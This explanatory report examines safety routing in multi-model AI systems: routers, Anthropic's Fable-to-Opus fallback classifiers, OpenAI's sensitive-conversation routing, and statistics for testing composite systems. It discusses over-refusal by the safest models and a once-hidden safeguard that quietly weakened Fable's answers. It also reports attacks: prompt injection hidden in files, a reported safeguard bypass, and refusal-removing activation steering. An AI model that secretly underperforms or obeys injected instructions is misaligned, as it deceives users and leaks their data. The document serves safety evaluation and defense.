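The router that sent 96% of harmful prompts to Mistral also sent GPT-4o a whole set of very simple sums and programming exercises that the weaker model could handle just as well. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers react more to the category of a request than to its difficulty. They attribute the routing of harmful prompts to the training data, because 45 of the 48 that went to Mistral closely resembled examples in it. One plausible mechanism is that people rarely vote for refusals, so the safer model gets no credit in the votes for refusing harmful requests.

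All these models are now old, and Mistral-7B had unusually weak safeguards. The small open models that Mishra and colleagues tested in 2026 complied with harmful prompts far less often, so sending a plainly harmful prompt to a small model is probably less dangerous than it was. The stronger model also isn't always the safer one. Kassem and colleagues found that one commercial router sent about 69% of the harmful prompts to the stronger of its two models, while another sent about 10%, but they didn't measure which model in each pair was safer.

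### When usefulness and safety rank models differently

*Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 open-weight models by usefulness on ordinary questions and by security, which includes refusing harmful requests, resisting malicious instructions and protecting private data. Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first for security but ninth for usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth for usefulness but ninth for security. A router that always picked the most useful model could therefore make a system less safe, even if cost didn't matter.

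The best limit on answer length also differed between usefulness and security. Qwen3-Coder-30B's usefulness score rose from 10.4% to 79.4% as the limit rose to about 4,000 tokens. Its security score peaked at a limit of 120 tokens, where its usefulness score was 40.5%.

Zhang and colleagues ran every combination of the 12 models and 12 length limits on 38,869 requests, about half of them security-related, and used the results to train and test routers. Across a range of costs, they scored each router by the percentage of the gap between random choice and a perfect selector that it closed.

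On security requests from the same sources as the training data, existing routers scored between 17 and 39. On requests from other sources, at least three did worse than random choice, with scores as low as −14.3, and two others scored 0.3 and 1.2. Some of these routers were at a disadvantage because they could choose a model but not a length limit. However, the one that scored 0.3 could choose both.

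The router that Zhang and colleagues built predicts usefulness and security separately. It also estimates the probability w that a request is security-related, and then scores each option as

(1 − w) × predicted usefulness + w × predicted security

before subtracting a penalty for cost. Its three versions scored 67 to 72 on security requests from familiar sources and 46 to 50 on those from new ones. They also scored higher than every older router on ordinary questions, so the improvement in security didn't come at the expense of usefulness.

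These scores show that a router must be trained for safety to provide any. But they compare routers with random choice, which is a very weak baseline, so they don't show that routing is safer than using one good model. In data that Bhatti and Vaddina analysed, choosing at random among 44 models gave harmful replies to 33.6% of requests, and a perfect selector would have given none. A router reduced the rate to 8.4%, closing 75% of the gap, but using the safest of the 44 models for every request gave a rate of 3.3%.

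### Which fixed model is a fair comparison

The 3.3% figure has its own flaw, because it comes from the model that proved safest on the same requests used for the comparison. A company choosing a model before launch doesn't have those results. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much this hindsight matters.

Bhatti and Vaddina used published results from Helm Safety, the safety section of Stanford's Helm leaderboard, in which 44 models had each answered the same 393 harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) describes seven categories of requests, including cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. Two language models had judged every reply, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted a reply as harmful if either judge did.

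The router predicts from the words of a request how likely each model is to reply harmfully, then picks the model with the lowest predicted likelihood. A tuning step sets how much weight the predictions for individual requests get relative to each model's average. At one extreme, the router uses only the averages, so it sends every request to the same model.

A safety router is partly meant to handle requests unlike those it has seen before. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore split the seven categories into five groups, trained the router on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. They compared the router with two fixed models, one chosen using the training categories and the other chosen in hindsight using the test requests. The table gives the average share of harmful replies. For the smaller pools, the average covers 200 random selections of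 models.

| Models in the pool | Router | Fixed model picked beforehand | Fixed model picked with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.3% | 23.0% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 19.5% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| 44 | 8.2% | 11.3% | 0% |

In every row, the router fails less often than the fixed model picked beforehand and more often than the one picked with hindsight, so showing only one of these comparisons would mislead readers. The model picked with hindsight has a failure rate 4.3 to 11.3 percentage points lower than the one picked beforehand.

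The 0% in the last row shows how unrealistic the hindsight comparison can be. In each of the five tests, at least one of the 44 models happened to give no harmful replies, and the comparison uses such a model each time, even though every model gave at least one harmful reply across all 393 requests.

Picking the fixed model after seeing the test results can't make it look worse, because no other model failed less often on the test. Part of its advantage over a model picked beforehand is luck, since the model that does best on a small test is often not the best in general. Bhatti and Vaddina prove that if the test requests are independent draws, luck contributes at most √(ln k / 2n) on average for k models and n test requests. With 44 models and about 79 requests per test, that limit is 15.5 points. The model picked beforehand may also really be worse on the test requests, because safety on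 the training categories doesn't guarantee safety on new ones.

### Familiar requests and new kinds of harm

To isolate the effect of new categories, Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the comparison with requests divided at random, so that every category appeared in both training and testing. Picking the fixed model with hindsight then lowered the failure rate by only 0.3 to 3.0 points. The router beat even the model picked with hindsight at every pool size, by 1.5 to 3.6 points on average.

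The router did better because it could use what it had learned about each category. One measure of its predictions is how often it rates a request that draws a harmful reply from a model as riskier than one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5, while the router scored 0.86 on categories it had seen before and 0.65 on new ones. If one model is weak on cybercrime and another on misinformation, a router can learn to avoid both weaknesses, but that knowledge helps little with requests in other categories.

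With unfamiliar categories, the tuning step usually made the router send every request to a single model. In 91.5% of tests with two models and 80.9% of tests with five, this was the same model that had been picked beforehand as the fixed choice. Almost all of the router's advantage over the fixed choice came from sometimes choosing a different single model, not from matching requests to models.

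With the full pool of 44, for example, the router used the same model as the fixed choice throughout three of the five tests, so it diverted no requests. In the other two, it sent every request to one different model, which gave harmful replies 7.7 points less often on average. The router therefore diverted an average of 40% of requests across the five tests, and 40% of 7.7 points gives the 3.1-point advantage in the table. A company could get the same benefit by choosing that model instead of running a router.

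Diverting a request away from the safest model did the most damage on the hardest requests. Bhatti and Vaddina grouped requests by how many of the 44 models answered them harmfully, and looked at routers choosing among three models. Diversion raised the chance of a harmful reply by an average of 0.7 percentage points on requests that fewer than 15% of models answered harmfully, and by 33 points on those that 50% to 70% answered harmfully. Part of this difference is automatic, because harm can't rise much on requests that nearly every model refuses. But it also makes sense that diversion is riskier when most models fail.

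Zhang and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because their new sources covered the same nine kinds of security problem as their training data.

### How much the size of the effect varies

The range of 4 to 11 points does not hold across safety tests in general. When Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the two-model comparison on several other collections of safety results, the effect was much smaller. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 87 models and 5,694 prompts, hindsight changed the fixed model's failure rate by 0.5 points with categories held out and 0.02 points with a random division. Only three of seven collections showed a clear difference between the two methods by the test the researchers had set in advance. In three of the others, some models gave no harmful replies, which left little for hindsight to improve.

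Even on Helm Safety, the results depend heavily on one category, requests for copyrighted text, which make up about a quarter of all requests. Without them, hindsight's extra advantage on unfamiliar categories fell from 4.1 points to 1.1 in two-model pools. The results also depend on the judge. For the full pool, hindsight was worth 11.3 points when either judge could mark a reply as harmful, 9.2 under the Llama judge alone and 1.2 under the GPT judge alone. In small pools, however, hindsight was worth more on unfamiliar categories under both judges.

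Picking the comparison model with hindsight is also harmless in some settings. LLMRouterBench, a large accuracy benchmark, does this, and Bhatti and Vaddina found that it made no difference for the full pool of 20 models. One model led by enough that it was the best on both the training and test questions.

### Four routers that couldn't find the right model

Even in a fair comparison, a router can't do well if it can't tell from the request which model to use. Chen tested this with 15 models on a mix of maths, science and general-knowledge questions. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 92.3% correctly, and a perfect selector would have reached 96.7%, a possible gain of 4.4 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 6.2). Chen then tried four routers.

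| Router | Share of the possible gain captured |
|---|---|
| Simple statistical model using the question's words and subject | 9% |
| Stronger model predicting whether each member would be right | −9% |
| Model predicting the best member directly | −127% |
| GPT-5-mini, given a description of each member's strengths | 0% |

The first router's 9% is about half a percentage point, and its interval runs from −67% to 50%, so the router may have gained nothing. The third lost more accuracy than a perfect selector could have gained. GPT-5-mini sent every question to the best single model. Bhatti and Vaddina saw the same fallback to one model with unfamiliar harms.

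Chen's explanation is that when strong models disagree, the question contains little information about which of them will be right. For example, a model may answer wrongly because of a slip late in a calculation, which no router can foresee by reading the question. Questions that every model fails also limit how well a router can do, but these routers fell too far short of that limit for it to be the obstacle.

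Chen picked the best single model using the same questions used for scoring, a fault that Bhatti and Vaddina criticise. This makes the routers look somewhat worse than they should. The distortion is probably small, because the questions were of familiar kinds and one model was clearly the strongest, and it can't explain the third router's large loss.

Other researchers have had more success. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* reports that, on the RouterEval benchmark, capable routers can beat the best single model when the models they choose from have different strengths. Routing for safety may also be easier than routing for accuracy, at least for familiar harms, because a request's wording usually shows its subject and a model may be fairly consistent in whether it will discuss that subject. Bhatti and Vaddina's results with random divisions fit this explanation,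 while Chen's trials measured only accuracy.

### The safest model and harmless requests

If a router often ends up using one model, a company might prefer to pick the safest model and send it every request. But the safest model can refuse more harmless requests. Of the 44 models on Helm Safety, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, and only seven refused them more often. The exact ratio is uncertain because Bhatti and Vaddina picked this model with hindsight and the two judges disagreed considerably about which models over-refuse.

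The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas showed that a safe model can also be helpful. But a company that looks only at harm cannot screen out exceptions such as Llama-3-8B, which complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic prompts but refused 11.12% of harmless ones.

Routing is most likely to be useful here, because a system could send suspicious requests to a cautious model and everything else to a more helpful one. Suppose the cautious model complies with 3% of harmful requests and refuses 15% of harmless ones, while the helpful model complies with 10% and refuses 5%. With a router that classifies 90% of each kind correctly, the system would comply with 3.7% of harmful requests and refuse 6% of harmless ones. Compared with using the cautious model alone, harmful compliance would rise by 0.7 percentage points and over-refusal would fall by 9.

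That calculation assumes the router's mistakes are unrelated to the models' failures. In practice, the harmful requests that a router misclassifies as harmless are likely to be disguised ones, which the helpful model also tends not to recognize as harmful. If the helpful model complied with half of these misrouted requests, the system's rate of harmful compliance would be 7.7%, more than twice that of the cautious model alone.

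## What deployed products show

Anthropic and OpenAI have both put safety routing into public products, but they switch models in opposite directions. When someone asks Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, for help with work that could also help someone make a weapon, Anthropic passes the request to a less capable model from its Opus series. OpenAI's system was meant to pass sensitive or emotional messages in ChatGPT to a model that would handle them more carefully, such as a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that OpenAI had started testing this (quoted in Willison, 2025).

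### Two reasons to switch models

Products route these two kinds of message differently because they carry different risks. Someone who wants to build a weapon gains more from a stronger model, so a weaker model's answer is less dangerous if a refusal fails. Someone in distress is more likely to be hurt by a careless reply, so their message should go to whichever model handles such conversations best.

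Switching to a weaker model can reduce harm even if that model answers dangerous requests more often. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 dangerous requests, and the strong model would have answered 10 of them while the weaker model answers 50. If each of the weaker model's answers helps an attacker only a tenth as much, the total help falls by half. Refusing every flagged request would be safer still, but users whose harmless requests were flagged by mistake would get no answer.

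### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and can stop Fable from answering. They check users' requests and, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable's outputs. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, says they check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A web page can therefore trigger a switch to another model even if the user has typed nothing suspicious.

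The classifiers cover four subjects. Opus 5.5 has a similar arrangement, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes.

| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could serve medicine or weapons | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers |
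| Some work on building frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | An Opus model answers | Blocked outright |

Anthropic's own apps notify the user that the model has changed and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

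Developers who build their own products on Claude have to request the fallback. Otherwise, a flagged request returns a refusal, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). Once a conversation has switched to Opus, later requests go straight there with no marker in the reply, and only the usage record reliably shows which model answered. It is up to the developer to tell the product's users.

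Anthropic has kept the strong safeguards on its newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5's model switches for cybersecurity and biology were visible from the start. The safeguard against frontier language model development was initially hidden, and it didn't switch models. Fable still answered, but with what Anthropic's system card called "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

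After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison quotes its announcement that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week. The changelog in Anthropic's revised system card confirms that this safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model, and Fable's help page lists it with the other visible safeguards. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of restriction entirely.

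The hidden version affected few requests, but users could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Anyone measuring Fable's abilities or failures would have had the same problem.

### A filter that was too broad on purpose

Users objected to the visible safeguards too. Soon after the launch, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples were spreading online and that the filters seemed "quite sensitive". Anthropic had expected this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers flag anyway, so that only clearly safe requests get through. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

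Anthropic launched Fable with almost every biology request blocked. It had concluded that the model could give malicious users significant help they could not get elsewhere, with potentially catastrophic results, and that waiting for a more precise filter would delay the whole model's release by weeks or months.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. With advice from experts, the company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now usually reach Fable, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

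If the new classifier catches everything it should, at least 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks in those tests were unnecessary. Anthropic checked that it would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate for either version. The 85% reduction means users are interrupted less often, but the new classifier may also miss dangerous requests more often.

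The cybersecurity filter became stricter before it became more precise. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags routine coding more often.

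Anthropic considered the original breach minor because weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was measuring harm only by how much an answer adds to the help people can already get elsewhere. The fallback design depends on the same standard, since a harmful answer from Opus matters less if an attacker could have got it anyway.

By September, Anthropic was reporting that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests, according to software blogger paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026).

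### How often the switch happens

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. Independent testers often saw more, because their tests contain more science and security questions than ordinary conversations do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects their figures from June 2026. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks. The Agents' Last Exam team reported about 35% on its test of long tasks. Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

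Vals AI also scored the product with and without its fallback model. On graduate-level science questions, Fable and Opus 4.8 together got 93.2% right, but counting Fable's refusals as wrong lowered the score to 55.6%. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable.

A fallback rate measures how often a filter triggers, which is a poor guide to how much misuse it stops. If one session in 1,000 involved a real attempt at misuse and 5% of sessions fell back, at least 98% of the sessions that fell back would be harmless, even if the filter caught every attempt.

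Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, comparing them on the same tasks shows how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap equals three or four tasks, and chance could account for a good part of it, since each score has a standard error of about two points. But Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened. According to paddo, none of the tasks was about cybersecurity.

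### When the fallback model is the weak point

One of Anthropic's main safety results from the June launch was that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. This result doesn't apply to the product most people use, because Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests during the test, while the product passes them to Opus 4.8. The test also included no attempts to evade the safeguards.

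Anthropic tested attacks on the whole Fable 5.1 product, with the fallback switched on, and paddo quotes mixed results from the system card. On a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, the product switched to a fallback model on 23% of attempts and was still the most robust that Anthropic had tested. Against a stronger attacker, it switched on 64% of requests, and every successful attack came from a reply by the fallback model rather than from any of Fable's own 2,826 replies. In a test of models operating a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks involved a fallback model.

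The classifiers sent Opus the requests that looked most suspicious, so Fable may have faced easier ones, and these figures don't prove that it would have resisted the attacks that beat Opus. In the system card's alignment assessment, which is a more direct comparison, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was "slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. By that measure, the combined system did slightly worse than its best model alone.

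Whether this matters depends on the kind of attack. If a user asks for help with a weapon, a less capable model limits the damage even when it complies. Prompt injection is different because the user is often the victim. An agent doesn't need to be especially capable to do serious damage by following a hidden instruction to leak someone's files, so users are safer with the model least likely to follow such instructions. A classifier triggered by suspicious text in a file may switch the user to a model that is more likely to follow any instructions hidden there.

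### OpenAI's router and its single-model scores

GPT-5 originally combined a fast model for most questions with a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router chose between them. According to OpenAI, the router considered the type and complexity of the conversation, whether it required tools, and whether the user explicitly asked the model to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on which models users switched to, which replies they preferred and whether answers were correct. None of these signals measures harm directly, and preference data had led the routers that Kassem and colleagues tested to choose poorly.

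The routing of sensitive conversations was a separate addition. Turley was responding to "strong reactions" from users of GPT-4o, an older model, who had noticed a change in its replies. He said that the routing worked message by message and that any switch away from the default model was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked, whereas Claude's apps tell users about a switch without being asked.

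OpenAI's published safety scores don't show whether this routing helped. The GPT-5 system card reports scores for the fast model and the reasoning model separately. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers sensitive conversations, compares two versions of the fast model, from 15 August and 3 October. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules fell from 72.7% to 7.4% in conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 49.3% to 2.4% in conversations about unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

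These improvements came from updating one model, and they are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, so the older version was bound to score poorly. Still, improving the default model reduces what a safety router can add. On the mental health cases, a router could have prevented at most 7.4 failures per 100 after the update, compared with 72.7 before it.

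Anthropic largely fixed a similar problem without routing. Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, so Anthropic changed the standing instructions that the model receives in its chat app.

OpenAI said at GPT-5's launch that it planned to combine the models into one "in the near future", but in November 2025 it still had a router, called GPT-5.1 Auto. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) again scores the models separately, and mentions routing to "specific safer models" as a further step OpenAI could take if needed. These descriptions are more than a year old and may not apply to today's ChatGPT.

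Measuring how much harm routing prevents would require comparing similar users with and without it. Mythos's users aren't a suitable comparison group for Fable's, because Anthropic vets them and few are likely to attempt misuse. OpenAI already runs suitable experiments. Before releasing GPT-5.1, it gave some users the new models and others the old ones, then compared how often each group received undesirable replies in sensitive conversations.

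Results from real users sometimes contradicted those from the difficult test cases. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on test conversations about emotional dependence but better with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the improvement with real users. Most of the other differences among real users were too uncertain to rely on, because bad replies were extremely rare and the groups were fairly small. OpenAI could test its safety routing the same way, by switching it on for one group and off for another, but it would need much larger groups to detect a difference.

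## How to evaluate a composite system

A trial on real users, like OpenAI's, comes late in an evaluation because it gives some of them the worse system. Before launch, a company can only test a composite system on prompts it has collected or written. Most published safety scores describe single models, and checking each member's score is not enough to evaluate the composite.

### Why safe members can make an unsafe system

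The member models' individual scores do not measure the effect of the rule that combines them. If two of three models would comply with a harmful request, the system complies under a majority vote but refuses if any one model can veto.

A member's score also depends on which requests it receives. Suppose a model complies with 1% of plainly worded harmful requests and 30% of disguised ones. On a test in which 5% of the harmful requests are disguised, it complies with about 2.5% of all the harmful requests. If the model serves as the fallback behind a filter, and 60% of the harmful requests that the filter passes on are disguised, it complies with about 18% of the harmful requests it receives.

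Bhatti and Vaddina found that the same attack could raise or lower a system's estimated harm, depending on its fallback models. They studied AI agents that read files containing an attacker's hidden instructions. GPT-5.4 noticed the instructions in 22.6% of runs, but in only 3.0% when the attacker picked the wording it was least likely to notice. Bhatti and Vaddina then used logged runs to estimate the harm from a system that hands the task to a fallback model whenever the first model raises no alarm, so fewer alarms send more tasks to the fallback. When the fallbacks included Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacker's choice of wording lowered estimated harm by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points, because Sonnet resisted nearly all of the wordings. Without Sonnet, it raised estimated harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. Evaluators could not have predicted either result by testing only how well GPT-5.4 notices attacks.

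Members can also do things together that none of them can do alone. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that two agents can each be incapable of reaching a forbidden outcome and still reach it when combined. In the smallest example, the outcome requires two abilities and each agent has only one. For instance, one agent might be able to read patients' records but not send anything outside the hospital, while another can send email but not open the records. Each would pass a test for leaks on its own, but the two together could leak a record.

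The example works only because the rule requires both abilities at once. If every outcome needed just one ability, a pair of agents could reach only the outcomes that one or the other could reach alone, so testing each agent separately would be enough.

Spera acknowledges that the proof is deliberately simple and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The theorem shows that testing each member separately can't guarantee a safe system, but it doesn't show how often safe members make an unsafe one. Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, and 42.6% of the records included steps that needed two or more abilities together. Most such steps are presumably harmless, like issuing an itinerary once both the flight and the hotel are booked, so the figure shows only that they are common. The theorem matters most for agents that share tools or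 act on one another's output. It matters less for a vote that picks one of three chatbot answers, because voting adds no new ability.

The theorem suggests a check that a company can make before testing. The company lists the smallest sets of abilities that would lead to a forbidden outcome, then checks whether the members' pooled abilities contain any of them. Computing the list can take a long time for a large system, but the company needs to do it only once for a given set of rules. The harder problem is that someone must first think of every dangerous combination.

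### A procedure

The test itself has six steps:

1. Write down what counts as a harmful output, and how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful output.
2. Choose the best single model on separate data, and name it as the comparator before the test begins.
3. Set aside whole categories of harm that nobody uses to choose models, train a router or set a threshold.
4. Run every member and the complete system on the same prompts, both harmful and harmless.
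5. Record which members failed on each prompt, and count the prompts on which all of them failed.
6. Repeat the test whenever a member or the combination rule changes.

The company needs to write down the standard first because people apply vague standards differently, as Mishra and colleagues' two annotators did. It also has to choose the comparator using separate data, because choosing it after seeing the test results makes it look better than it is.

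Results from the held-out categories can vary widely, so a single average isn't enough. In Bhatti and Vaddina's two-model tests, the advantage of picking the comparator with hindsight ranged from 1.3 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on which group of categories they held out. Even a broad set of categories will miss some harms. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) audited three safety benchmarks for AI agents by turning each one into a set of safety rules, giving an agent those rules, and looking for situations where it still acted unsafely. The benchmarks missed more than 20% of the unsafe patterns.

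Running the members and the system on the same prompts shows whether a failure comes from the combination or from a member that would have failed anyway. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, that researchers can easily mistake a member's own failure for one caused by the combination. The system also has to be tested with the settings that customers get. Anthropic's cyberattack test of Fable 5, for instance, did not meet this requirement because it left out the fallback model.

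Bhatti and Vaddina recommend publishing each prompt's result and category. Others can then recalculate the comparison with a different comparator or different held-out categories.

### An example with 600 harmful prompts

Suppose a company tests models A, B and C on 600 harmful prompts. A gives a harmful answer to 30 of them, B to 36 and C to 48. The company had already named A as its comparator. The table shows how the failures might overlap.

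| Models that fail | Prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 529 |
| A only | 7 |
| B only | 10 |
| C only | 23 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A and C | 5 |
| B and C | 8 |
| All three | 12 |

The models' failure rates are 5%, 6% and 8%. If they failed independently, all three would fail on 0.024% of prompts, or about 0.14 prompts out of 600. They actually fail together on 12, so the all-fail rate, β, is 2%, more than 80 times the rate expected under independence.

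Twelve is a small count, so the company should report a range. The standard exact method, Clopper-Pearson, gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.0% to 3.5% for the true rate. If the true rate were 1.0%, the chance of seeing 12 or more joint failures would be about 2.5%. If it were 3.5%, the chance of seeing 12 or fewer would also be about 2.5%.

The textbook formula based on a normal curve gives 0.9% to 3.1%, which understates how bad β might be. With no failures, the formula gives 0% to 0%. *Position* (2025) argues against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

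Chen uses the lower end of the interval to decide whether a router or vote is worth building. Model A fails on 5% of prompts and β is probably at least 1.0%, so no rule that picks one of the members' answers is likely to cut the failure rate by more than about 4 percentage points. If that isn't worth the cost of running three models, the company doesn't need to build either one. This calculation treats A's 5% as exact, but its interval runs from about 3.4% to 7.1%, so a cautious company would allow for that too.

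A majority vote would fail on 31 prompts, one more than A alone. It succeeds on the 7 prompts where only A fails, but fails on 8 where A succeeds and is outvoted by B and C. Because every model answered the same prompts, the company can ignore the other 585, where A and the vote have the same result. A split of 7 to 8 is no evidence that either is safer.

A system that refuses whenever any of the three models refuses would fail on 12 prompts, 18 fewer than A. Suppose the company also runs 600 harmless prompts, of which A refuses 18 and at least one of the three models refuses 54. Compared with A, this veto rule then prevents 3 harmful outputs per 100 harmful requests and adds 6 needless refusals per 100 harmless ones. If 1% of the product's traffic is harmful, the rule prevents 30 harmful outputs and adds 5,940 needless refusals per 100,000 requests, or 198 needless refusals for each harmful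 output prevented. If the company has decided that one harmful output is as bad as 50 needless refusals, the rule is worthwhile only if more than about 4% of the traffic is harmful.

The company should also check which categories the joint failures come from. If 8 of the 12 came from a held-out category with 60 prompts, β would be 13% in that category and 0.7% elsewhere, so the overall figure of 2% would not be accurate for either.

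The table predicts the results of a vote or a veto, but the company should still run the real system. If the veto failed on 20 prompts instead of the predicted 12, the software joining the models might be at fault, perhaps because it truncates long conversations before passing them to one of the models. The table can't predict the result of a discussion or a synthesis.

### What zero failures would permit

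Suppose instead that the three models never failed together on the 600 prompts. If the true rate of joint failure were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.5%, so the result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.5%. For n prompts, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At a rate of 0.5%, a product that received a million similar harmful requests could give 5,000 harmful answers.

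*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to public safety tests. A model that fails on one harmful prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Getting that chance below 5% would take more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest test reviewed in the paper had 2,100. On the 600 prompts in the example, the same model would have about a 55% chance of a perfect score.

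A composite system needs even larger tests, because its maker usually hopes that joint failures are very rare. In the example, independence predicts a joint failure rate of 0.024%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 12,500 prompts with no joint failures.

The rule of three also assumes that the prompts are independent samples of what the system will face, so fifty rewordings of one request don't count as fifty tests. An attacker's prompts won't resemble a random sample either. If the judge catches only 60% of joint failures, the upper limit on the joint failure rate after 600 clean results rises from 0.5% to about 0.8%.

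### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most tests take one answer per prompt, but a language model can refuse a request many times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent each of StrongREJECT's 313 harmful queries to five small open models 10,000 times, without trying to bypass their safety training. They also took one answer per query with the randomness turned off.

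| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling increased the number of queries that got a harmful answer by a factor of 6 to 60. It also showed a difference in safety between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had looked equally safe after one try.

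The last column counts a query if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is not the rate at which it complies. The column is also sensitive to mistakes by the model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of queries with only safe answers as having a harmful one. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, but some of the rarest failures may still be false alarms.

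Sampling each model repeatedly on the same prompt shows whether it fails there rarely or often. If the models answer separately, the chance that all of them give a harmful answer to a prompt is the product of their individual chances on that prompt. Suppose three models each comply with a request 1% of the time. All three comply only one time in a million, so an attacker who tried 10,000 times would have about a 1% chance of getting past a veto, but would almost certainly get past any one of the models. If each model complies with another request half of the time, a single attempt gets past the veto 12.5% of the time. Averaging these products over all the prompts gives β, even if no joint failure has been observed on the prompts where it is rarest. Multiplying the models' average failure rates instead would repeat the mistake that gave 0.14 joint failures in the 600-prompt example.

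Sending every query 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper method:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal.
2. Sample answers from the unsafe version, which complies much more often.
3. Divide the probability that the original model gives to each harmful answer by the probability that the unsafe version gives to it.
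4. Add up these ratios and divide by the total number of answers sampled.

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also makes failures more common, in order to measure whether fine-tuning has made a model safer. Comparing 2,000 ordinary answers from each version typically can't show this because neither version fails.

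Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents the models in its system from other firms can't use it. The tests covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

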